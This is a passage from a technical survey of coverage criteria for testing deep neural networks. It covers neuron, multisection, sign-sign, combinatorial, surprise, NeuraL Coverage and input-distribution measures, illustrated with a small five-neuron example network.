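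*Top-k neuron coverage* compares neurons within a layer. A neuron counts as covered if, for at least one test, its activation was among the k largest in its layer:

TKNCov(T, k) = (number of neurons ever among the top k of their layer) / |N|

In the five-neuron network with k = 1, any input above 0 covers h1, which has the largest activation in the first layer. It also covers g, which ranks first in the second layer with an activation of 0 because it is the only neuron there. Inputs above 0 can't raise coverage beyond 40%, because h1's activation is always larger than those of h2, h3 and h4. The measure therefore counts g as covered, although g never turns on, and leaves out h3, the neuron that causes the fault.

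### What the finer measures cost

These measures do not fill up after a handful of tests. Odena and Goodfellow write that boundary coverage is also easy to exhaust with few examples, but that doesn't fit Ma and colleagues' results, in which 10,000 images reached between 8.6% and 43.3% on three digit networks. The difficulty with the finer measures is that each has a setting with no obvious right value. For LeNet-4 and the same 10,000 images, Ma and colleagues report:

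| Measure | Setting | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | k = 1,000 | 70.4% |
| k-multisection | k = 10,000 | 39.7% |
| Neuron boundary | Range seen in training | 9.1% |
| Neuron boundary | Range extended by half a standard deviation at each end | 0.7% |
| Neuron boundary | Range extended by one standard deviation at each end | 0.3% |
| Top-k | k = 1 | 62.2% |
| Top-k | k = 3 | 85.1% |

The network and the tests are the same in every row. Ma and colleagues left the choice of the best settings to future work.

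The number of tests also limits the k-multisection score. A test gives each neuron one activation, so it can hit at most one of that neuron's sections. For two large networks that classify photographs, Ma and colleagues used 5,000 test images and up to 10,000 sections per neuron. With 10,000 sections, any 5,000 images could score at most 50%. The actual scores were 13.5% and 22.8%.

The same arithmetic complicates their main evidence for the measures. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), DeepGauge had no test generator, so Ma and colleagues used existing methods to make adversarial inputs. They measured the coverage of the original test images, then added an equal number of adversarial ones and measured again. On LeNet-4 with k = 10,000, coverage rose from 39.7% to as much as 52.3%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates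 a better chance of detecting defects.

But the second suite was twice as large, and adding tests cannot lower coverage, so it is unknown how much of the increase came from the images being adversarial. A fairer comparison would have added the same number of ordinary images. Neuron coverage barely changed in the same experiment, so the finer measures respond to something it misses.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

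Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. In *coverage-guided* fuzzing, the tool keeps a collection of inputs, called a corpus. It picks one, alters it at random and runs the program on the result. If the altered input hits a new target, the tool adds it to the corpus, where it can be altered again. Otherwise the tool discards it. The tool also checks each run for the errors the tester is looking for and saves any input that causes one.

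Odena and Goodfellow applied this loop to neural networks in TensorFuzz. Their tool alters images by adding random noise, with an optional limit on the total change so that the image still shows the same thing. It alters text by deleting, inserting or replacing one character at a time. It more often starts from inputs recently added to the corpus, because these are more likely to lead to new coverage. Unlike DeepXplore, it doesn't need gradients.

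The coverage measure determines which partial progress the fuzzing loop keeps. Suppose a fuzzer steered by neuron coverage has 0.3 and 0.7 in its corpus for the five-neuron network. If it changes 0.7 to 0.8, no new neuron turns on, so it discards 0.8. The corpus will not grow until a single change produces an input above 0.999. With k-multisection coverage and 1,000 sections for h1 between 0 and 1, the input 0.8 hits a new section and stays in the corpus. So might 0.9 after it, which lets the search move gradually towards the last section, where 99 per cent of inputs trigger the fault. Random guessing would do about as well with only one input number, but in an image with thousands of pixels, the chance of finding the right input with a single change can be tiny.

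Later fuzzers, including DeepHunter and ADAPT, used the finer measures for this purpose. *RobOT* (2021) describes DeepHunter as picking its seeds at random and ADAPT as using several adaptive strategies. TensorFuzz compares whole sets of activations instead of counting neurons one by one.

In one experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately poor implementation of its *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no image in MNIST caused a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that made the calculation return "not a number". This kind of fault suits fuzzing because the computer can recognize it without knowing the correct answer.

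The loop stops when the suite reaches a chosen level of coverage or the computing budget runs out, as Guo and colleagues describe. A fuzzer with a target of 100% neuron coverage on the five-neuron network would always use up its budget, because no input in the domain activates h4 or g.

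## Coverage of relations between neurons and of whole layers

A test suite can turn on every neuron in a network and still miss most of the combinations of neurons that can be on together. For example, if one test turns on neuron A but not B, and another turns on B but not A, both neurons are covered, but neither test shows what happens when both are on. Researchers have therefore proposed criteria whose targets involve several neurons. By Guo and colleagues' count, these make up about two thirds of the structural criteria for feedforward networks, in which data passes through the layers in only one direction.

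### Adapting MC/DC to neurons

MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a program's decision can change the outcome on its own. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted this idea to neural networks in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). A neuron's activation depends on the neurons in the layer before it, so they treat the neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Each target is a pair of neurons, one condition and one decision. Covering a pair takes two inputs, because the tester has to observe a change between the first input and the second.

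A neuron can change by switching between on and off, which Sun and colleagues call a sign change. It can also stay on or stay off while the sum it receives changes by a large amount, which they call a value change. The tester decides what counts as large, for example a doubling. Combining the two kinds of change gives four criteria:

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Decision neuron |
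|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | Switches | Do not switch | Switches |
| Value-sign | Changes value without switching | Do not switch | Switches |
| Sign-value | Switches | Do not switch | Changes value without switching |
| Value-value | Changes value without switching | Do not switch | Changes value without switching |

Sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC. In full, two inputs x₁ and x₂ cover the pair (i, j), where i is a neuron in one layer and j a neuron in the next, if all of the following hold:

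- Neuron i is on for one of the inputs and off for the other.
- Every other neuron in i's layer is on for both inputs or off for both.
- Neuron j is on for one of the inputs and off for the other.

A test suite's coverage is the fraction of neuron pairs that at least one pair of its tests covers.

Part of a small network from Sun and colleagues' paper shows how this works. It has two inputs, p and q, three condition neurons and one decision neuron, d:

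```
a = relu(4*p + q)
b = relu(-2*q)
c = relu(q - p)
d = relu(2*a - 7*b + c)
```

| p | q | a | b | c | Sum received by d | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Neurons a and d both switch on between the first input and the second. Since b and c have the same activations in both rows, the change in a must have caused the change in d, so the two inputs cover the pair (a, d).

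The number of targets grows with the product of the sizes of neighbouring layers. One of the networks that Sun and colleagues tested has hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of 67, 22 and 63 neurons. Neuron coverage has 152 targets in these layers, while the connections between them alone give 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 neuron pairs. To save effort, the tester can keep only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision. Sun and colleagues found that this gave similar coverage and a similar share of failures.

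The tool generates tests with linear programming, a method for finding the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU network becomes linear once the tester fixes which neurons are on and which are off. The tool starts from an existing image and fixes the on and off states that the target requires. The solver then finds the most similar image that produces those states. If the two images are close but the network gives them different labels, they count as an adversarial example.

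On ten networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, the generated tests covered 86.7% to 100% of the sign-sign targets and at least 93.9% of the targets of the other three criteria. Of the sign-sign test pairs, 5.8% to 18.9% were adversarial examples. Neuron pairs deeper in the network were often harder to cover, and Sun and colleagues recommend starting from a larger set of images when this happens. More images will help only if the uncovered pairs are reachable, and nobody established whether they were.

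Sun and colleagues also compared sign-sign coverage with neuron coverage on ordinary images, starting with images of the digit 0 and adding the other digits one at a time. Neuron coverage exceeded 90% with the zeros alone. Sign-sign coverage rose steadily as they added digits and was still well under 50% with all ten. Sign-sign coverage therefore reflects the variety of the test data much better than neuron coverage does.

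High coverage is weak evidence of a network's quality. Sun and colleagues trained a large network with 14,208 hidden neurons and a small one with 1,536, then generated tests for neuron pairs in both. Coverage for one group of pairs was 99.7% in the large network and 100% in the small one, but adversarial examples made up 1.6% of the large network's tests and 7.6% of the small one's.

### Where the analogy with program logic weakens

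A condition in a program is either true or false. A neuron that is on also has a size, and sign-sign coverage does not hold the sizes of the other neurons constant. Sun and colleagues' own illustration of the criterion shows why this matters. It uses two different inputs to cover the same neuron pair, (a, d):

| p | q | a | b | c | Sum received by d | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
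| 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −14 | 0 |

Here a and d both switch off. Sun and colleagues count a neuron that receives a sum of exactly 0 as on, so b is on in both rows and the criterion treats it as unchanged. But b's activation rises from 0 to 2, which turns d off. If b had stayed at 0 while a switched off, d would have received 0, which still counts as on. If a had stayed at 0.4 while b rose to 2, d would have received −13.2 and switched off anyway. The two inputs therefore cover the pair (a, d) without showing that a had any effect on d.

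The criteria that rely on value changes depend on how the tester defines a large change. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to at least double for sign-value coverage and to grow at least fivefold for value-value coverage. They did not specify how much the condition neuron had to change. Without a minimum, two inputs that satisfy value-sign coverage for one condition neuron also satisfy it for every other neuron in that layer. The high value-sign scores therefore give little information about individual conditions.

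The analogy also fails when a target remains uncovered. If a condition in an aircraft's software never affects its decision, an engineer can check the requirements to see whether it should. No requirement states that neuron a should be able to switch neuron d, so the engineer has nothing to check a missed neuron pair against.

### Combinations of neurons in one layer

Most faults in configurable software come from interactions among a few settings. Testers therefore often try every combination of values for any two or three settings, rather than for all of them at once. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to neural networks with a tool called DeepCT, which treats each neuron in a layer as a setting with two values, on and off.

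A group of t neurons has 2ᵗ combinations of on and off. *Dense* coverage counts each combination separately:

dense coverage = (combinations hit, summed over all groups of t neurons) / (2ᵗ × number of groups)

*Sparse* coverage is stricter. It is the share of groups for which the tests have hit all 2ᵗ combinations. In a layer of 100 neurons, the number of dense targets grows as follows:

| Neurons combined (t) | Groups | Targets |
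|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 19,800 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 1,293,600 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 62,739,600 |
| 100 | 1 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Many of these targets may be unreachable, even when every neuron can switch on and off. In the first layer of the five-neuron network, h1, h2 and h3 turn on in that order as the input x rises from 0 to 1, and h4 never turns on. The inputs 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.999005 produce every on/off pattern the layer can produce in this domain. With t = 2, the layer has six groups of neurons and 24 combinations. These four tests cover 15 of the combinations, so dense coverage is 62.5%. The other nine are unreachable. For example, no input turns on h2 while h1 is off. Sparse coverage is 0%, because every group has at least one unreachable combination. No test suite can score higher on either measure, but these four tests still miss the fault.

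Ma, Zhang and colleagues tested DeepCT on two digit classifiers. They first made 10,000 randomly altered copies of each of 1,000 correctly classified images, which exposed errors on 266 of the images in at least one of the two networks. They then sampled 50 of the remaining 734 images. On these, nearly 10% of DeepCT's tests were adversarial once it had worked through all the hidden layers, so DeepCT found errors that random testing had missed. But the comparison doesn't show which method is better overall, because it left out every image on which random testing had found an error. The researchers recommend trying random testing first.

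### Paths and important neurons

A path criterion combines neurons from different layers. Guo and colleagues describe DeepPath, a 2019 proposal whose targets are sequences of neurons through consecutive layers, each with a specified on or off state. If every layer has 100 neurons, each step has 200 possible combinations of neuron and state, which gives 40,000 targets for paths through two layers, 8 million for three and 1.6 billion for four.

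One way to shorten the list is to keep only the neurons that matter to the network's decisions. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's output, divides the output among the neurons of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input.

*NPC* (2022), short for neuron path coverage, uses a relevance technique to find the critical neurons in each layer for a given input, then links them into a *critical decision path*. It groups inputs with similar paths, on the assumption that they share the same decision logic. One version of the criterion compares which neurons lie on a test's path, and the other compares how active those neurons are. NPC's paths are closer to program paths than DeepPath's are, since they follow the neurons that produced the answer, but they depend on the relevance technique identifying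 those neurons correctly.

*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) uses relevance to choose neurons within a layer. Its criterion works as follows:

1. The tool selects the neurons that contribute most to the network's decisions.
2. It sorts each selected neuron's activations on the training data into clusters of similar values. The tool chooses the number of clusters automatically.
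3. It lists every combination of one cluster from each selected neuron. Coverage is the share of these combinations that the tests hit.

With three clusters per neuron, six neurons give 3⁶ = 729 targets and ten give 59,049. Each test hits at most one target, so 10,000 tests could cover at most 17% of the targets for ten neurons. Each cluster contains activations that training inputs produced, so it is reachable by itself if the declared domain includes the training data, but a combination of clusters may be unreachable.

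Selecting neurons by relevance can also exclude the neuron that causes a fault. If inputs to the five-neuron network are spread evenly from 0 to 1, h1 contributes 0.5 to the output on average, while h3 contributes 0.00005. A criterion that kept only the neuron with the largest average contribution would keep h1 and discard h3, which causes every failure.

### Surprise coverage

Surprise coverage measures how much a test's activations differ from the network's activations on its training data. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) argue that a suite should contain inputs ranging from familiar to very unusual, because networks are likely to make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. They record the activations of many neurons for each input, called its *activation trace*, and compare the traces in two ways.

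*Likelihood-based surprise* is −log f(x), where f(x) is the estimated density of training traces around the new trace. It is high where training traces are rare.

*Distance-based surprise* applies to classifiers. For an input x, A is the distance from its trace to the nearest training trace that the network assigned to the same class as x. B is the distance from that training trace to the nearest trace of any other class. The surprise is A / B.

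For example, suppose the trace consists of a single neuron. The training inputs of class 1 gave it activations of 1 and 2, and the only training input of class 2 gave it 5. The network assigns a new input with an activation of 3 to class 1. The nearest trace of class 1 is 2, so the distance A is 1. The distance from 2 to the trace of class 2 is 3, so the surprise is 1/3.

To turn these scores into coverage, the tester chooses an upper limit U and divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets:

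surprise coverage = (number of buckets that contain at least one test's surprise) / n

Without the limit on surprise, the list of targets would be infinite, because an input can in theory be arbitrarily surprising. Kim, Feldt and Yoo also see little value in extremely surprising inputs. A photograph of a traffic sign would be a surprising input for a network that classifies animals, but irrelevant to the network's task.

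The upper buckets may be impossible to fill, because the tester chooses U and may set it higher than any surprise the network can produce. Suppose the neuron in the example can only produce activations between 0 and 6 in the declared domain, and the network chooses class 1 below 3.5 and class 2 otherwise. The greatest possible surprise is then 0.5, at an activation of 3.5. If the tester sets U to 2 and uses four buckets, every surprising input falls in the first one and coverage can never exceed 25%. If U is 0.5, a suite can fill all four. If U is below 0.5, coverage leaves out the most surprising tests.

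In the example, the greatest surprise is easy to calculate. A real network's activations are also bounded if its inputs are, but finding the greatest surprise would require knowing which traces the network can produce. Without that knowledge, a tester can't tell whether an empty bucket is untested or unreachable.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo found that surprise scores could separate adversarial images from ordinary ones very well on MNIST, and nearly as well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Retraining networks on additional adversarial images with a broad range of surprise scores improved accuracy on such images by up to 77.5%. These results support using surprise to select inputs, but they don't show that a suite that fills all the buckets is complete.

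### NeuraL Coverage

All the criteria above divide activations, or distances between them, into separate pieces. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object that this discards information about how neurons work together. They propose *NeuraL Coverage*, or NLC, which measures the spread of a whole layer's activations directly. (The conference version appeared in 2023.) They first set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

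1. It should describe a neuron's continuous output precisely.
2. It should measure correlations between neurons.
3. It should take into account how a layer's outputs are distributed.
4. It should respond to density, meaning where outputs cluster and where they are rare.
5. It should be able to use information from the training data.
6. It should work through matrix operations, which graphics processors carry out quickly.
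7. It should be cheap to update when a new test arrives.
8. It should have no settings for the tester to choose.

The sixth requirement came from practical experience. Yuan and colleagues found that tools guided by earlier criteria spent more than 80% of their time calculating coverage, and that rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them over 100 times faster. The eighth addresses criteria whose results change completely with their settings. On the same networks and images, neuron coverage barely rose with one threshold, while a count of top-k patterns with k = 10 rose by one for every image.

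The formula for NLC uses *covariance*, a standard measure of whether two quantities vary together. For neurons a and b,

cov(a, b) = average over the suite of (a − mean of a) × (b − mean of b)

This is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and negative if one rises as the other falls. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its activations spread. For a layer of m neurons n₁ to nₘ, the score is the average size of all the covariances:

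score of layer = (1 / m²) × sum over all i and j of |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

NLC is the sum of the scores of all layers.

In the five-neuron network, a suite of the inputs 0 and 1 gives h1 activations of 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.25, and h2 activations of 0 and 0.5, with a variance of 0.0625. The covariance of h1 and h2 is 0.125, which the sum includes twice, once in each order. With the tiny contributions of h3, the total is about 0.563. Dividing by 4² gives a score of 0.035 for the first layer.

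Yuan and colleagues compared NLC with ten earlier criteria. They left out sign-sign coverage because it applies only to ReLU networks and required too much computation on large ones. They also left out neuron path coverage, partly because it requires access to the network's weights. To test whether the criteria respond to diversity or just to the number of tests, they compared the full set of test images with two artificial suites made by adding random noise to 100 of those images. One suite was the same size as the full set and the other was ten times as large. They expected the full set to score highest and the smaller artificial suite lowest.

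On most of the earlier criteria, the suite with the most tests scored highest. NLC ranked the suites in the expected order in every comparison, for three image classifiers on two collections of photographs and for one text classifier. For the image classifier ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, the real images raised NLC by 1.03 over the training data, the larger artificial suite by 0.47 and the smaller one by 0.05.

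NLC also did well as a guide for fuzzing. Each tool ran for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours on ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, the altered images that the tools kept caused the following numbers of errors:

| Guide | Images kept | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| NLC | 10,000 | 8,716 |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 9,380 | 5,983 |
| None (random changes) | 10,000 | 4,730 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,817 | 1,063 |
| Distance-based surprise | 889 | 743 |
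| k-multisection coverage | 0 | 0 |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, 9,975 of the 10,000 images that NLC kept caused errors. The images also scored as more natural on two standard measures, and their errors involved more classes than those found with any other guide.

### The 2026 critique

Five researchers criticized NLC in 2026. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had also proposed surprise coverage, which did poorly in many of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons. But the five researchers' main objections are mathematical, and a reader can check them by hand.

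Kim and colleagues used an example with activations of ±10 and ±5 to show that extra tests can lower NLC, and that updating the score only when it rises makes the result depend on the order of the tests. To measure this effect, they shuffled the same test images 20 times for each of three networks. The gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet.

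In the five-neuron network, adding the input 0.5 to the suite of 0 and 1 lowers the first layer's score from 0.035 to 0.024. No suite in the domain has a higher NLC than the original two tests, because variance is greatest when half the values lie at each end of the range. Those two tests expose the fault only because it lies at the top of the range, and they would miss a fault in the middle.

NLC also has no upper limit, and Yuan and colleagues advise developers to make the score as high as they can. They suggest that when the score stops rising, it is a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. The two-test suite is a counterexample, since its score cannot rise any further. NLC also has no common scale between networks. The same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images raised it by 1.03 in ResNet50, 0.61 in MobileNet-V2 and 403.95 in VGG16.

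When a criterion sums scores over layers, one layer can make up most of the total. If the output y of the five-neuron network counts as its own layer, its score for the tests 0 and 1 is 0.3025, about 90% of the total. Kim and colleagues found the same imbalance in real networks, where the last layer supplied more than 89% of NLC in every case. They accept that one could defend this on the grounds that later layers represent more meaningful features, but Yuan and colleagues intended NLC to include information from all layers. Reporting a separate score for each layer would solve the problem, although one test suite might then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

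Kim and colleagues also argue that adding up covariances loses the structure that the measure was supposed to capture. They give two covariance matrices for three neurons:

```
4 1 0        4 0 2
1 4 1        0 4 0
0 1 4        2 0 4
```

In the left matrix, the first neuron varies with the second and the second with the third. In the right matrix, the first varies with the third and the second is independent. Each matrix's entries add up to 16, so NLC is the same for both. Kim and colleagues propose using the determinant instead, which is 56 for the left matrix and 48 for the right. They acknowledge that it would still have no upper limit and could fall. Another drawback is that the determinant is 0 whenever a neuron in the layer never varies. In the five-neuron network, h4 is always 0 in the domain, so the first layer would score 0 whatever tests were used.

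Kim and colleagues also object to the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who assumed that real images are more diverse than noisy copies of 100 images and should therefore have higher coverage. Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on how one measures it. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images kept most of the full set's diversity by one measure based on the distribution of neuron activations. They add that even a diverse test suite can have low coverage if it consists mainly of unusual cases.

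Yuan and colleagues also assumed that suites that reveal more faults should have higher coverage. Kim and colleagues disagree because, in ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually covers less code than a broad suite that exposes none. Their objection seems right, and it applies to any study that judges a coverage criterion by its response to adversarial examples, including several that introduced the earlier criteria.

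Another assumption was that images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer make a poor test suite. Kim and colleagues tested this with 101 *mutants*, copies of a network with deliberately introduced faults. The ordinary test images detected 44 mutants and the altered images detected 46. The difference is too small to show that altered images are better, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they are worse. The two studies' comparisons are also not quite the same, since Yuan and colleagues altered only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images, while Kim and colleagues describe altering the whole test set.

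Kim and colleagues concede that thresholds divide neuron outputs artificially, and they consider the eight requirements valuable. They also describe the fuzzing study as properly designed, which fits their view that NLC can help tools that generate tests.

### A list of targets or a measure of spread

Kim and colleagues trace NLC's problems to the first and eighth requirements. A criterion that doesn't divide continuous outputs into pieces has no targets to count, and without settings, nobody can choose where the pieces should begin and end.

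With discrete targets, coverage is a percentage that can only rise, and a tester can ask whether a particular missing target is possible. In the five-neuron network, for example, a short argument proves that "h2 on while h1 is off" is impossible in the domain. NLC has no separate targets to check this way. A tester could try to prove an upper limit on a network's NLC score, but in the five-neuron network two tests already reach that limit.

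Discrete targets require someone to choose the divisions, and the network's faults may not match them. In the five-neuron network, a test can turn on h3 and still miss the fault. Using more buckets makes the divisions finer, but it also adds targets, some of which may be unreachable.

Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure based on volume might avoid the choice. For a single neuron, volume is the distance between its lowest and highest activations. The tests 0.2 and 0.9, in either order, give h1 a range of 0.7, and further tests cannot reduce it. The full range of h1 in the domain is 1, so its coverage is 70%. But the tests 0 and 1 would score 100% and leave everything between them untested. For whole layers, Kim and colleagues expect such measures to be hard to compute and to express as an intuitive percentage. The tester would also need to know the full range of activations that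 the network can produce in the declared domain, which no test suite can establish.

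## Coverage of the input space and of valid inputs

A coverage criterion can take its targets from the inputs instead of the neurons. Only 12.7% of the criteria that Guo and colleagues reviewed use only inputs and outputs. The practical advantage of these criteria is that their targets can describe things people recognize, such as rain or a bend in the road.

The tester divides the inputs into regions and counts a region as covered once a test falls inside it. Single inputs can't serve as targets because there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1, and any finite set of points makes up a zero fraction of that range.

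For the five-neuron network, dividing the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals gives ten targets. Tests at 0.05, 0.15 and so on to 0.95 cover all ten, but none triggers the fault. With 1,000 intervals, almost any test in the last one would trigger it. Smaller regions help, but a test that covers a region shows only what the network does at one point in it.

A tester can easily reach these targets, for example by entering 0.35 to cover the interval from 0.3 to 0.4. A target can be impossible to reach only when the regions describe something about the world.

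### Counting combinations

If each of ten input features is divided into ten intervals, the input space has 10¹⁰ (10 billion) cells. Testing one input from each cell would take almost four months at a thousand tests per second.

*T-way coverage* makes the list shorter. It works like DeepCT's dense coverage of neurons, except that the targets are combinations of intervals within each group of t features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations, which makes 4,500 targets. For n features with v intervals each, the number of targets is the number of groups of t features multiplied by vᵗ:

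| Features combined (t) | Groups | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 45 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 120 | 120,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 10,000,000,000 |

Each test covers 45 of the 4,500 pairwise targets, one for each pair of features. A suite needs far fewer than 4,500 tests to cover them all, but it needs at least 100, because each pair of features has 100 combinations.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage score as the proportion of valid t-way combinations that appear in the test set. Counting only valid combinations keeps impossible ones out of the denominator.

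Pairwise coverage works well when failures depend on one or two features. But if a driving system fails only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the vehicle ahead is white, a suite can cover every pair of these conditions without ever combining all three. Unlike most ordinary software, many learned models give outputs that vary randomly, so *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* warns that testing each combination once may be inadequate.

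Input coverage does not depend on the network. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl count this as an advantage, because developers retrain networks constantly and each new version changes the neuron-based scores. In their example, two equally good networks use different activation functions. A single input brings neuron coverage close to 100% in the network whose function always outputs values above 0, but the same input scores much lower in the network whose function ranges from −1 to 1.

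The independence has a price. Like code coverage, input coverage can't distinguish the faulty five-neuron network from the repaired one.

### Coverage of described operating conditions

Pixels make poor features because a 256 by 256 image has 65,536 of them, and you can tell almost nothing about what the image shows from a combination of two pixel values. Engineers who test a driving system can instead list the conditions it will operate in, such as weather, road type and lighting, and label each test image with them.

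*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) turns such a list into a criterion called *k-projection coverage*, which adds weights and rules to t-way coverage. With 20 conditions of three values each, there are 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 complete scenarios but only 1,710 pairs of values. The same formula gives 30,780 triples, although the paper prints 10,260, apparently by mistake.

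The weights let engineers demand more tests for important conditions. If rain has a weight of 3 and a curve has a weight of 2, the pair "rain on a curve" needs 3 × 2 = 6 images, and a seventh adds nothing to the score. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with six data points, three conditions of three values each, and a weight of 2 for every value. Three of the points share one scenario, two share another and one is alone in a third:

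| What the criterion combines | Data points counted | Data points required | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single conditions | 15 | 18 | 83% |
| Pairs | 18 | 108 | 17% |
| Complete scenarios | 6 | 216 | 3% |

(The bottom row follows from their definition. The counts can exceed six because one data point counts towards several conditions or pairs.) The same data can therefore cover nearly all the combinations or almost none, depending on how many conditions the engineer combines.

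Their driving example has six conditions:

- weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy)
- lane orientation (straight or curvy)
- number of lanes on the car's side of the road (one or two)
- the lane the car is in (first or second)
- whether there is a vehicle ahead
- whether there is an oncoming vehicle

These make 96 complete scenarios and 70 pairs of values. One pair is impossible, because a car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. The engineers state this as a rule, and the tool removes the pair from the denominator, which leaves 69. The same rule excludes 24 of the 96 complete scenarios.

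Cheng and colleagues started with five images. Their tool repeatedly chose the scenario that would cover the most remaining pairs, then produced a matching image with a driving simulator. Six new images were enough to cover all 69 pairs, but the experiment didn't measure whether the eleven images exposed any errors in a detector.

To exclude combinations correctly, the tool has to check each one against all the rules together. Suppose one rule allows snow only on mountain roads, and another forbids mountain roads with three lanes. Neither rule alone excludes snow on a three-lane road, but together they do. For pairs or triples, the tool can check each combination separately with a logic solver. Exact coverage of complete scenarios is much harder to calculate, because the tool must count all the scenarios the rules allow.

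Like the constraints that chip designers give to a formal tool, these exclusions can rule out situations that actually occur. For example, a car overtaking on a road with one lane in each direction briefly drives in the oncoming lane, and the rule may wrongly exclude this, depending on how the engineers number the lanes. The solver can prove that a combination contradicts the rules, but people have to judge whether the rules describe real traffic correctly.

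The labels also group together a lot of variation. "Rainy" applies to both drizzle and a downpour, and a single image of either is enough to cover it. A condition that nobody listed, such as smoke, produces no coverage targets.

### Learning the features from data

Many datasets come without a list of features, so researchers have trained a second network to find them. A *variational autoencoder* consists of an encoder, which reduces an image to a short list of numbers called a *latent vector*, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximate image from that list. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt images resemble the originals. It also pushes the latent numbers towards a standard bell curve centred on 0.

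This can work because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. For example, each image in dSprites, an artificial dataset of simple shapes, has 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers. But the images differ only in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position, so five numbers could describe any of them.

Byun and colleagues call their version *manifold combination coverage*. They encode the tests into latent vectors of d numbers and cut each of the d dimensions into k intervals, placed so that each interval holds an equal share of the training data. Coverage is then

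MCC(T) = (number of cells that contain at least one test) / kᵈ

In a small demonstration with handwritten digits, Byun and colleagues divided each of two dimensions into ten intervals, giving 100 cells. Their suite of 45 images, which deliberately left out all the 2s and 6s, covered 34 of the cells. When they ran points from the empty cells through the decoder, some came out as 2s and 6s, so a tester could use the criterion to see what was missing, which a missed neuron would not indicate.

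For their main experiment, they trained three networks for each of three tasks: recognizing digits, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and predicting a car's steering angle. They divided each of seven latent dimensions into five or six intervals, which makes 78,125 or 279,936 cells. For each criterion, they went through a large pool of images in random order and kept an image only if it raised coverage, up to 10,000 images. Even a suite of 10,000 images could therefore cover at most 12.8% of the 78,125 cells or 3.6% of the 279,936.

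On the steering task, 31% to 65% of the tests selected this way exposed a failure, compared with 16% to 17% of randomly selected tests. The pool for this task came from different driving conditions than the training data, so a criterion that rewards variety had an advantage. The method made little difference on CIFAR-10. On digits, 7% to 8% of its tests exposed a failure, compared with 11% to 12% of randomly selected tests, though some suites may have run out of new cells before they reached the limit. Choosing the images on which the network was least certain exposed more failures on all three tasks.

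Manifold combination coverage produced more balanced test suites than random selection did. Byun and colleagues scored how closely the label proportions in each suite matched those in the training data, with 1 meaning an exact match. On the steering task, random suites scored about 0.64 and suites selected with their criterion scored 0.76 to 0.81.

### Input Distribution Coverage

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, criticize an earlier form of this method by Byun and Rayadurgam. It requires every complete combination of intervals, which for several of the datasets in their study would mean about 10⁸¹ targets. It also gives credit for meaningless images, because an encoder produces a latent vector for any input at all. Their own criterion, IDC, works as follows:

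1. The tester trains a variational autoencoder on the same data as the network under test.
2. A detector screens each test. It continues training the encoder briefly on that one image, and if the autoencoder's estimate of how probable the image is rises sharply, the image was unlike the training data. The tool discards it.
3. The encoder converts the remaining tests into latent vectors. The tool ignores *noise dimensions*, which hardly change from one image to another.
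4. The tool discards any vector that lies unusually near to the centre of the latent space or unusually far from it.
5. It cuts each remaining dimension into intervals that are equally probable under the bell curve.
6. It counts the t-way combinations that the tests hit and divides by the number of feasible ones.

The fourth step discards vectors near the centre because a random point with many coordinates is very unlikely to have all of them close to 0. Most points therefore lie in a shell around the centre. The tester chooses how much of the distribution the shell contains, for example 95% or 99.99%.

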